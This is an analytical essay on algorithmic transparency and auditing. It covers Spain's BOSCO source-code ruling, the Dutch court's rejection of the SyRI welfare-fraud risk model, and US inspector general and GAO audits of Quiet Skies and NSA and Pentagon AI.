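On November 27, 2024, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the state had to release the code, the central question in Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). The transparency council, which had by then changed its view on access to algorithms, stopped defending its 2019 decision. The court heard the case on July 8, 2025, and ruled for Civio on September 11.

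The state lost the intellectual property argument, although it was right that it owned the program. The court held that BOSCO was a computer program and not a legal rule, and Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied. But Spain's transparency law allows a limit on access only if it is justified and proportionate in each case. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, whereas the state had created BOSCO because the law required it, for a public purpose and not to compete in a market. The risk of copying alone therefore could not outweigh the interest in checking the program.

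The court could not re-examine the evidence that disclosure carried a security risk, but it could decide whether that risk justified a refusal. The lower courts had never weighed the risk against anything. The National Cryptologic Centre had written that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of "any" application more severe. This generality weakened the state's case, because accepting the argument would prevent anyone from obtaining the code of any public program, and the law contains no such absolute exemption. The court added that the code held no applicants' personal data, and that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

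It also thought the danger was limited because BOSCO did one narrow job, which the state itself had called merely auxiliary. This argument is less convincing, because the state's experts feared that an attacker would use BOSCO to get into other databases, and a small program can be a good way into a large network.

But the case for access was strong. An error in BOSCO affects everyone in the same position, whereas an official who misreads a rule harms only that official's applicants. Such an error is hard to notice because refusals come without reasons. The Tribunal Supremo also pointed out that Spain had no independent authority to supervise these programs. Civio's claim might have been weaker if a competent outside body had already been auditing BOSCO. The functional documents that had satisfied the first judge could not show whether the code followed the law.

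### What the judgment leaves closed

Civio says the ruling now applies to any public algorithm or program that affects citizens. The duty to weigh the interests does apply that broadly, but the result will vary. The court said that confidentiality, data protection and security must come first when the circumstances of a case require it. The facts of the BOSCO case favored disclosure because the state owned the code, the program decided on a social benefit automatically, and the experts had described the risk only in general terms. A vendor's trade secret, unlike BOSCO's copyright, would at least have a commercial purpose. The court also allowed the state to raise new grounds for secrecy during a lawsuit, so a requester who defeats one ground may face others.

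A right to see the code also does not include a right to publish it. To protect the state's copyright, the court suggested that the ministry could forbid Civio to share or reuse the code, make it sign an undertaking, or impose a duty of confidentiality, much as the protective order in Houston did for the teachers' expert. These conditions would make access safer, but only Civio would be able to check the code, even though the court had praised scrutiny by many independent readers. Civio might also have trouble proving an error if it could not quote the code.

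The precedent is also less useful for machine learning. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so its code contains the reasons for its decisions. Cabo told the European AI Fund that the code alone may not be enough for a learned model.

### After the judgment

The court ordered the state to provide the code, but Civio wrote in its management report for 2025 that it had not received it by the end of the year, and complained of a "gap between theoretical and actual transparency". Civio publishes the lawsuit files, including the functional analysis and the test cases, on a page titled *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, where the latest document is the judgment. It does not appear to have announced receiving the code, or any findings from it, since then. The errors publicly attributed to BOSCO are therefore still the ones Civio reported without seeing the code. Civio is independent of the ministry,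 and its work on the documents suggests that it could judge the code, but the audit lacks access to it.

Some Spanish institutions have moved further than the ministry. The transparency council had begun to favor access to algorithms by January 2024, well before the Supreme Court ruled. In November 2024 the data protection agency found that BOSCO makes automated decisions about individuals and doesn't just look up information, which helped Civio in court. Madrid's city government studied the judgment in a report that traces how decisions on access to algorithms have evolved since 2016 (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025). Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, credits the ruling with consolidating algorithmic transparency, but it is unclear whether ministries now release code without a lawsuit.

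The judgment does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe. According to FSFE, France has treated source code as a government document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer lost a bid for the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

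## The Dutch welfare-fraud model: secrecy to stop people gaming the rules

Unlike Spain, which published the rules for its electricity discount and withheld only the code, the Dutch government withheld both for its System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI selected people for investigation into benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. Officials refused to reveal what led the system to flag someone because they expected cheats to adapt. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation without having seen the model.

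### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI combined files that different agencies held on the same people. The files could come from municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the Employee Insurance Agency, the Social Insurance Bank (which handles state pensions) and the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate. At least two of these bodies had to form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a particular project. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, fines, benefits, pensions, housing and whether a person had health insurance. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify.

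The agencies sent their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, kept the key in a separate file, and ran the coded records through a risk model. If the model flagged a person or an address, the foundation decoded those records and passed them to the ministry. Analysts at the inspectorate then removed false alarms and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the agencies in the project, and the police and prosecutors could also ask for it. The report could stay in a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person about it, although they could find out by asking.

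The coding protected people the model did not flag, because the ministry never received their names. But they had no way of knowing that the model had processed their records.

During the lawsuit the state described the scoring in outline. Each indicator was worth points, rarer indicators were worth more, and a case that reached a fixed cut-off became a potential hit. As an invented example, suppose an indicator found in one household in 100 is worth 2 points, one found in one in 1,000 is worth 3, and the cut-off is 4. A household with very low water use (2 points) and very low electricity use (2 points) gets flagged. Adding the points treats the two indicators as independent, as if only one household in 100 × 100 = 10,000 had both. But people who are often away use little of both, so the combination may occur in nearly one household in 100. An auditor would look for overlaps like this and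 check how many flagged households had cheated, since many unusual households are honest.

SyRI ran only in what the state called problem districts. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) traces five projects from 2015 onward, which achieved very little. In Eindhoven, the team had so much trouble with the data that it largely worked around SyRI in half of the investigation and did not use it in the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI found nothing that investigators had not already found another way, and nobody pursued its leads. Rotterdam dropped one project after a month for lack of capacity, and Haarlem ended another for lack of time. Rotterdam's mayor canceled the last one in July 2019, after residents protested. According to The Correspondent's *An algorithm was taken to court and it lost*, SyRI had flagged 1,263 suspicious addresses in the city.

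### Would people have gamed it?

Two members of parliament, Verhoeven and Buitenweg (2018), asked the government to publish SyRI's data sources, algorithms and methods. They also asked for a technical audit for unintended effects such as discrimination, with published results. The state secretary for social affairs, Tamara van Ark, refused both requests. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2018), the lower house of parliament, she wrote that publishing the risk model would reveal the "modus operandi" and let potential offenders adjust their behavior.

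Whether she was right depends on the indicator. The state never released the full list, but the judgment quotes some examples from officials. One is a welfare recipient with savings in an account that the tax office knows about and the municipality does not. If he learned of this check, he could declare the savings, which would end the fraud, or withdraw them in cash, which would hide it. Another is a person who collects welfare as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as a married one. Someone who does live with a partner could correct the welfare claim, or remove the discrepancy by claiming to be single on both forms. Someone who rents several garages and registers several vehicles in a short time could register the next vehicle in a relative's name.

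So the gaming argument has some force. Much of what SyRI looked for was a mismatch between two agencies' records, and a cheat can remove it by telling both agencies the same lie. Publication would deter some people and let honest people correct an outdated address before an inspection, but the state had reason to worry that others would use the information to hide fraud.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for characteristics that people cannot change. Journalists obtained documents on similar later projects for Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*. The documents list age and gender among the data, and having a baby while on welfare as a single mother among the risk indicators. Publishing such characteristics would do the state little harm, and they are the ones outsiders would most want to check for discrimination. The ministry could have disclosed them and kept the points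 and the cut-off secret.

The risk of gaming also doesn't explain why van Ark refused the audit, since an auditor bound to secrecy would not have taught anyone to cheat. She said an audit was undesirable during the lawsuit, given the state's interests in the case. Her refusal looks like a mistake even from the state's point of view, because the state went on to lose for lack of evidence that the model was sound.

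### The fair-balance test

Several civil-rights groups and two writers had sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court ruled that the writers could not sue because they could not show that SyRI might have processed their data. This was hard to show because the system did not notify anyone. The court allowed the groups to sue in the public interest.

They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law, and only as far as "necessary in a democratic society" for an aim such as the country's economic well-being. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously. The groups described a dragnet that used deep learning, and the state described a simple decision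 tree that compared existing records. The judges could not tell who was right, because the state had shown them neither the model nor any other information they could verify.

Ministers had told parliament that SyRI was not a self-learning system. The court accepted this as a description of current practice but noted that the legislation would allow deep learning later. It also held that a risk report significantly affects the person it concerns, even if no investigation follows.

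The judges next agreed with the state that fighting fraud met a pressing social need, citing undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between half a billion and a billion euros in welfare fraud. The groups objected that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court answered that the Convention does not require a government to prove beforehand that an instrument works.

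The remaining question was proportionality, or whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's lives. The Hague District Court drew on an earlier European Court of Human Rights ruling about stored DNA profiles and held that a state using new technology has a special responsibility to get this balance right. The legislation had to contain enough safeguards against abuse and arbitrariness, and secrecy counted against the state on this point. The state said that the inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had proved themselves in practice, but gave no evidence for either claim. A person with a risk report could hardly contest it without knowing what had triggered it.

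The judges were also concerned about bias. SyRI had searched only poor districts, and the groups argued that closer searches there turn up more irregularities, which then seem to justify more searching. The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, but it found a real risk that the model would link suspicion to low income or an immigrant background, and no way to tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. The groups therefore did not have to prove a fault in a model they could not see, much as the Houston teachers did not have to prove that their scores were wrong.

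The judges objected to keeping the model secret without "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". They did not say that the state had to publish it. This suggests that the court might have accepted a secret model if the law had given someone independent the power to inspect it, though the court did not say what would have been enough.

### Checks by interested parties

The state could point to several internal checks. Each agency had to show that a project needed its data, a steering group advised the minister, the inspectorate validated the model and reviewed the hits, and officials had carried out a privacy impact assessment of the legislation.

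The court examined these and found no independent review of a whole project before it began. Each agency judged only its own files, so nobody had to consider whether combining them all was excessive. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in projects, and made the final selection of people to investigate. The state had not shown that the inspectorate kept these roles properly separate. The privacy assessment predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and officials had not done one for any individual project, although there had been only five.

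The Dutch Data Protection Authority was independent, but the legislation gave it only general supervision afterward. It and the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had criticized the plans before they took effect. Wieringa recounts that the two bodies considered the intrusion poorly justified, and that both houses of parliament then passed the law without debate. When the groups later filed a freedom-of-information request, the ministry released 64 of 113 documents, 52 of them only in part. It withheld audit reports and privacy assessments, so whatever checks the state had done could not reassure outsiders.

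### What the court left open

The judgment was narrower than its reputation suggests. The court did not decide whether the SyRI legislation was clear enough to be a proper legal basis, or whether SyRI broke the General Data Protection Regulation, including its ban on certain fully automated decisions. It accepted that agencies may use risk profiles and left in force their general power to share data to combat fraud. It also declined to order the state to destroy the data it had collected or to disclose the models from two of the projects, noting that administrative courts had a procedure for disclosure. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021), in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, conclude that the ruling offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general because it is tied to the circumstances of the case.

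The government announced on April 23, 2020, that it would not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands*. But Lighthouse Reports found that agencies had kept combining data to profile residents of dozens of low-income neighborhoods. Some project plans mentioned an algorithm for flagging suspicious addresses. It was the one from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Members of the coalition that had sued over SyRI, who were not neutral, saw the projects as a slightly adapted version of it. But the minister of social affairs also took the findings seriously and announced an external review.

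Parliament also passed a new data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which took effect on March 1, 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with organized crime, money laundering and criminal assets, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), so it does not simply bring SyRI back. Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, had called the legislation proposed after the judgment "arguably more invasive". Lawmakers amended the bill before passing it, and people now receive a notice when the partners exchange their data, according to the trade publication Computable. People received no such notice under SyRI. FNV still feared that the law would lead to another benefits scandal.

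### The Court of Audit

Meanwhile the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, had started to examine government algorithms from outside. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) contains a framework for judging them that includes both ethical and technical requirements. The government had no such set of basic requirements. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the office applied the framework to nine algorithms then in use. SyRI, which was no longer in use, was not among them. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements and six did not. The office had chosen high-impact or high-risk algorithms, so these results do not mean that two thirds of all government algorithms are deficient.

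Some of the faults were basic. The police did not check for bias in their system for predicting where and when incidents would occur. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and could not verify for itself that it worked, much as Houston could not verify its teacher scores. Six of the nine organizations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not credibly claim that secrecy was keeping their rules from cheats.

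One of the three algorithms that passed belonged to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, the foundation that had processed SyRI's data, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). That algorithm checks benefit payments. Its result does not apply to SyRI, but it shows that an outsider could audit this kind of system and publish a finding. The state secretary for digitization promised action at once, but the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

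In October 2024 the office counted 433 AI systems that agencies across the government were using or had tested, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the systems, and had entered only 5 percent in the public register of algorithms.

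In parliament, a motion by Van Nispen (2025) later called on the government to register every algorithm that might involve risk profiling. Another motion that year objected that ministers did not intend to give the Tweede Kamer their list of possibly illegal algorithms. The risk of gaming cannot easily justify withholding the list, because a cheat would learn very little from the algorithms' names.

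Even a published audit may not change much. In May 2025 the Court of Audit criticized an algorithm that the benefits agency has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer these parents a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. The auditors worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers against them, since colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, December 5, 2026) reported that the agency was still using the algorithm despite serious flaws and had not yet put it in the register.

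## What inspectors general could see and publish: airport screening and the NSA

The Dutch auditors came from a national office outside the ministries. In the United States, inspectors general do much of the same work from inside the agencies, where their staff already hold security clearances. In 2020 their offices audited Quiet Skies, a program that selected air passengers for extra screening, and in 2022 they evaluated AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The auditors had access both times, but the public could read only the airport report, with some passages blacked out, and almost nothing of the NSA report.

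### What the law lets an inspector general see

The Inspector General Act of 1978, now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, entitles an inspector general to timely access to all of an agency's records about the programs the office oversees. This right overrides any other law unless Congress has passed a provision that names the inspector general and limits the right, so an official can't refuse a file merely because it is classified. The Pentagon made this explicit in a 2013 instruction, which gave its inspector general's staff "expeditious and unrestricted access" to records at any level of classification once they had the right clearances. Only the Secretary of Defense could refuse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013). The need-to-know requirement, which can keep even a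 cleared outsider from seeing a file, is much less of an obstacle for these auditors.

An inspector general can subpoena records held outside the government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The power covers data in any medium and has no exception for trade secrets. An inspector general could therefore demand source code from a vendor that had refused to show it to the agency, as SAS refused to show its code to Houston's school district. Inspectors general may also hire experts and pay private firms to do audits, so an office without machine-learning specialists could bring some in.

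Inspectors general cannot subpoena federal agencies. If an agency unreasonably withholds a record, the act requires the inspector general to report this to the head of the agency. That helps when a junior official is withholding the record, but not when the head of the agency ordered it withheld.

An inspector general's reports to Congress do not need approval from the agency head or anyone else in the executive branch, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General. An agency has six months to decide what to do about a recommendation and should finish the work within a year of the report. After that, the inspector general must list any unfinished work in every semiannual report until the agency completes it.

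An inspector general may see nearly everything, but the act does not let them publish anything that another law keeps secret. The agency's secrecy rules therefore still determine how much the public can learn.

An inspector general can at least ask whether the secrecy is justified. In 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed Timber Wind, a secret project to build a nuclear rocket, after a complaint from the Federation of American Scientists. The review found that managers had not adequately justified the project's special secrecy and had protected some information "for reasons that were not related to national security". The project later ended, according to the federation's *DoD Inspector General Takes on Classification Oversight*.

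### How a secretary can stop an audit

An agency's head and deputy normally may not prevent its inspector general from starting or finishing an audit, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *IG Act* page. Congress made exceptions for security matters. The U.S. Code puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the Secretary of Defense's control for any audit that requires access to intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. It has a separate rule for four intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and another for Homeland Security.

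| Inspector general | Who can stop an audit | When it is allowed | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Secretary of Defense | If necessary to preserve national security interests | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| NSA and three other intelligence agencies | Secretary of Defense, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence | If necessary to protect vital national security interests | The secretary's reasons within 7 days, classified where appropriate; the inspector general may add comments |
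| Department of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | If necessary to prevent disclosure of the sensitive information, preserve national security, or prevent significant harm to US interests | The secretary's reasons, which the inspector general must receive within 7 days and forward within 30, with a response |

The Homeland Security rule is the loosest, since "significant impairment to the interests of the United States" could cover much more than security. It also has the best procedure for informing Congress, because the inspector general has to tell Congress whether the secretary was right.

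The duty to notify Congress makes it politically harder to stop an audit. But the notice comes after the decision, the committees cannot learn what the audit would have found, and no one has to tell the public. The exceptions also cover the subjects on which agencies are most likely to use secret AI. A secretary could have invoked them to stop either the Quiet Skies audit or the NSA evaluation, but both went ahead.

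### Quiet Skies

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, started Quiet Skies in 2012. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*, the program aimed to find passengers who might be dangerous but were unknown to TSA. Intelligence staff wrote rules for selecting them. One set, Silent Partner, selected passengers on flights into the United States. A subset of these, the Quiet Skies rules, selected people for extra screening on their later domestic and outbound flights.

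In 2018 TSA extended the program beyond the checkpoint, and air marshals began watching selected passengers in airports and on planes. Their checklist of behaviors included going to the bathroom, touching one's face and staring, according to The Points Guy's *TSA Quiet Skies under fire*. The press revealed the program that July. The reports raised concerns about legality and privacy because the passengers were not in any terrorist database, as HSToday recounts.

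The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) published its audit of Quiet Skies on November 25, 2020, measuring the program against TSA's own guidance and plans. It found that TSA had not properly planned, implemented or managed the program. TSA had set no performance goals or measures, did not always follow its own guidance, and had no central office to make sure its units handled passenger data properly. Some passengers selected for extra screening did not get it. TSA also failed to document required oversight meetings, according to AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*.

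The auditors concluded that TSA could not be sure the program made flying safer. They did not conclude that the rules picked the wrong people. TSA had told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, that effectiveness was hard to measure. TSA had tried only one method, which was to count how many Quiet Skies passengers the government later added to its watchlist of known or suspected terrorists.

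The count means little without a comparison. Suppose the rules selected 20,000 passengers in a year and 4 of them later ended up on the watchlist, while 100 of 5 million comparable passengers whom the rules did not select also did. Those rates are 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000, so the rules did about ten times better than random selection. With only 4 cases, though, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 times. TSA would also have screened 19,996 people who never joined the list. The comparison can also make the program look more accurate than it is, because an air marshal's report on a selected passenger might help put that passenger on the watchlist.

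The Points Guy reports that, according to the audit, the program led to only one passenger being denied travel in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. This figure does little to settle whether the program worked. Extra screening was meant to make sure that selected passengers carried nothing dangerous, and passengers could board if the search found nothing. Nobody can count the attackers who stayed away because they expected a search. Still, after eight years TSA should have been able to offer more than an explanation of why the program's successes can't be observed.

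### Data kept too long, for a secret length of time

TSA was supposed to take passengers off the Quiet Skies list after a set period. In 2017 and 2018 it discovered that software faults had kept some passengers on it longer. Techdirt's *TSA Oversight Says Agency's Suspicionless Surveillance Program Is Worthless* quotes the audit passage, in which the length of the period is blacked out. The audit also withholds the description of how travelers are cleared from the list.

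The department made the redactions to protect "sensitive security information", according to Judicial Watch's *TSA Program to Protect Aviation from High Risk Passengers Failing*. This legal category covers details that could help someone attack transportation. It is less strict than classification, which helps explain why the public could read most of the findings.

There is a decent reason to hide the period. Someone who knew that selection lapsed after, say, 60 days could fly into the country, wait 61 days and then board a domestic flight unwatched. But without the period, readers have trouble judging how serious the fault was. An auditor can instead publish the overrun as a ratio, for example that passengers stayed on the list twice as long as allowed, which an attacker could not use to plan a trip.

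The fault is also a good example of what outsiders would have missed. Without seeing the records, a passenger who kept being searched could not tell whether the rules had selected her again or the software had failed to remove her.

### What ended the program

TSA continued Quiet Skies and accepted both of the audit's recommendations, which called for better management and for ways to measure results. Hugh Handeyside, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), went further than the audit and told reporters that "the entire program must be dismantled". The audit had taken the program's existence as given and examined whether TSA ran it well. Roger Wicker of the Senate committee cited the findings in a letter to TSA's administrator.

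The program ended more than four years later, after a political dispute. In August 2024 Empower Oversight (2025), a group that represents whistleblowers, wrote to the inspector general and Congress about air marshals' surveillance of Tulsi Gabbard, a former congresswoman. Senators Chuck Grassley and Rand Paul then wrote to TSA. In June 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem announced that the program was ending. She said it had cost about $200 million a year without stopping any terrorist attacks, and accused the previous administration of using it for political purposes.

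The audit gave critics a reliable public finding that TSA could not show the program worked. The finding alone probably did not end Quiet Skies, since the program continued long after the audit.

### Evaluating AI at the NSA

The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of the NSA's AI in August 2020 and terminated it in July 2021, according to Inside Defense. The next month the office restarted it together with the NSA's own inspector general. The reasons for the termination are unclear, but the quick restart suggests the two offices wanted to rearrange the work. There is no public sign that the Secretary of Defense used the power to stop the evaluation.

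According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency*, the evaluation aimed to assess how the NSA was integrating AI into "signals intelligence operations" in accordance with Pentagon and intelligence-community guidance. Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Because the auditors were checking whether the agency followed guidance, their evaluation could be favorable even if a tool often mistranslated phone calls, as long as the guidance set no accuracy standard.

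The two offices issued the report on October 17, 2022, and classified all of it. A short summary later appeared in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). The NSA had taken steps to integrate AI into its operations but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its requirements for documenting AI tools. The Pentagon's AI center, which Congress had ordered to report on AI activities, could also improve that reporting. The offices made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon.

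An incomplete inventory can keep AI tools from being audited. If an agency has 100 tools but lists only 80, an auditor who picks from the list can't test the other 20, which may well be the ones nobody is supervising. Poor documentation also limits later audits. If nobody recorded which data a model learned from, or which version was running in March, an auditor can't reconstruct why it flagged a particular message that month.

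The summary does not mention error rates, tests of any individual tool, or effects on Americans whose messages the NSA collects along with those of foreigners. The classified report may cover these subjects, but the public cannot check, and so cannot know whether the auditors examined any models or only the rules for managing them.

It is also unclear whether inspectors general could have examined the models. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, then inspector general for the whole intelligence community, made AI oversight a main theme of his report and argued that inadequate oversight could reduce trust in the agencies. *Where is the investment in AI oversight, asks inspector general* (Strout, 2019) reported that his office had brought in AI experts to speak to the other inspectors general. That November, the office was still "mapping the landscape" of AI with help from universities and industry, according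 to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). The Pentagon's inspector general announced the first version of the NSA evaluation only nine months later.

Other inspectors general later passed the NSA office's audits division in a peer review covering the three years ending in March 2024. Such reviews check whether an office follows auditing standards and are not designed to show whether its staff can find a flaw in a neural network.

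### The ACLU's request

In March 2024, the ACLU filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the joint evaluation, the NSA's AI roadmaps and records of proposed uses of AI since January 2022, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. When the government did not release the documents, the ACLU sued the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that April.

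The ACLU (2024) argues that the public cannot debate AI surveillance without these documents. The NSA uses AI to gather information on foreign governments, help process human language, look for threats in computer networks and monitor its own analysts. The ACLU warns that bias in the training data could lead to unjustified scrutiny of individuals, and that a bad tip from the NSA to another agency could lead to a wrongful arrest. The ACLU has no more access to the tools than the rest of the public, so it can only describe what could go wrong.

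The lawsuit has had some effect, though how much is unclear. *Parties* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that in two lawsuits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA, probably including this one, the parties were negotiating over the records or the government had started to hand them over. The web page for the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) now has two notices. One labels the report classified and tells readers to file a request. According to the other, a copy is available in the office's reading room, where agencies post records they have released. A posted copy would have to omit whatever is still classified, so the findings may still not be public.

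### One law, three inspectors general

Congress later ordered more audits of AI in intelligence agencies through a law for fiscal year 2023. It asked auditors whether the agencies were adopting AI promptly and in line with certain policies, whether they had carried out the law's AI provisions, and what barriers were slowing them down. Congress was therefore at least as worried about agencies adopting AI too slowly as about faulty AI.

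The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), and published its findings. It reported that both were in the early stages of adopting AI, and that the FBI had published an AI policy, set up an ethics council and taken an inventory of its uses of AI.

The public findings on the NSA take up one sentence of the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which states that the agency's arrangements for governing AI were "still evolving" and that auditors found opportunities to strengthen them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the military with intelligence, released even less. A one-paragraph summary of the DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025) gives the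 audit's objectives and notes that it produced ten recommendations, but discloses no findings.

Some of this difference is reasonable, because the FBI does much of its work in the open and the NSA does not. A foreign government would benefit from knowing which languages the NSA's software handles badly, but much less from knowing how many tools are missing from the inventory or how many recommendations concern testing.

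The NSA's inspector general publishes this kind of information about other subjects. The 2023 semiannual report has more than a page on the agency's accounts. An outside accounting firm could not give an opinion on them because the NSA lacked evidence for some large balances, and the report describes five areas of serious weakness, including equipment that the agency could not value properly. Two years later the firm still could not give an opinion. So a private firm can audit parts of the NSA, and the inspector general can publish embarrassing results without revealing intelligence. An audit of AI could have a public version with similar detail.

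### Public reports on policy, classified reports on systems

The Pentagon inspector general also classified both its 2023 evaluation of how defense intelligence agencies use software for processing human language and its February 2026 evaluation of Maven, an AI program for analyzing imagery, at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) work on AI governance is public, with redactions. The auditors originally planned to examine the AI products that the AI office buys and develops, as well as its strategy and policy. They then limited the evaluation to strategy and policy, and left the products for a possible later one.

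The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI policy was overdue. The deputy secretary had ordered it in February 2022, and it was still a draft in June 2024. The delay also affects audits, because without a finished policy, auditors have fewer requirements to hold the department to.

In June 2026 the office announced that it would check the status of its open recommendations. The list in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) includes the evaluations of language software, Maven and the AI office, but not the NSA evaluation. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary name that the Defense Department adopted in 2025.) The Pentagon may have carried out the one recommendation addressed to it, but the announcement does not explain the omission.

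The NSA's 2023 public list of unfinished recommendations goes back to March 2011. It gives the date, report number and recommendation number of each item, but not what the NSA was supposed to do. A reader can see that the agency has left something undone for 12 years but can't tell whether it matters. By March 2025 the agency had 228 open recommendations.

### Dismissals and vacancies

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. One of them was the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, who had been the NSA's inspector general when the joint evaluation came out. The Homeland Security inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, kept his job.

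A president may remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person. Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. But she declined to reinstate the officials, because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

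The ruling shows how little the law protects an inspector general who displeases the president. The law requires notice and an explanation, but an inspector general fired without either may win in court and still not get the job back. The danger may be greatest in classified work, because if an inspector general is fired halfway through an audit of a secret system, the public may not know that the audit had begun.

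A vacancy can weaken an office even if no one is dismissed. After Storch left the NSA in December 2022, Kevin Gerrity became acting inspector general, and he still held that title when he signed the 2025 report. An acting official has not been through Senate confirmation, and one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who could grant it. There is no evidence that this affected Gerrity's work. Both reports say that the NSA cooperated fully and did not try to restrict access to records, and the 2025 report adds that the agency agreed to every recommendation.

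The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general, whose office made those ten secret recommendations, is in an even weaker position. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the agency appoints the inspector general and can remove one after giving Congress 30 days' notice with reasons.

### The dispute at Homeland Security

In March 2026 the Homeland Security inspector general complained to Congress that the department was obstructing his office's work. Such obstruction differs from a formal order to stop an audit, which the secretary must explain in writing within seven days. Congress receives that explanation and the inspector general's answer. A department that merely delays access to a database creates no such record and can say it is still considering the request.

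An inspector general in this position cannot subpoena the department, and the act's procedure for an unreasonable refusal is to report it to the secretary. That leaves Congress, which can hold hearings or attach conditions to the department's budget. Its committees can also request the records directly, because even a formal order to stop an audit does not limit their legal right to seek information.

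## Congress's auditors at the Pentagon: the 2026 report on military AI

Unlike an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, and the defense secretary has no legal power to stop its audits. GAO's October 14, 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examines how the Pentagon applies its principles for the responsible use of AI. The auditors found that the department had left many of its plans unfinished and most of its central oversight posts empty. The report contains much less evidence about whether any particular AI system works.

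### What GAO can demand

GAO evaluates federal programs on its own initiative, when either house of Congress orders it to, or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. GAO testified in 2001 that almost 90 percent of its staff time that year went into work for members of Congress. Congress, rather than the agencies, therefore largely chooses what GAO examines. The October report came from a request in a Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill.

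The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* entitles the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to any agency records the office needs for its work. If an agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can send the agency's head a written request. After 20 days without access, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president and Congress, and can sue 20 days after that. In theory, this is a stronger remedy than an inspector general has, who can only complain when refused records.

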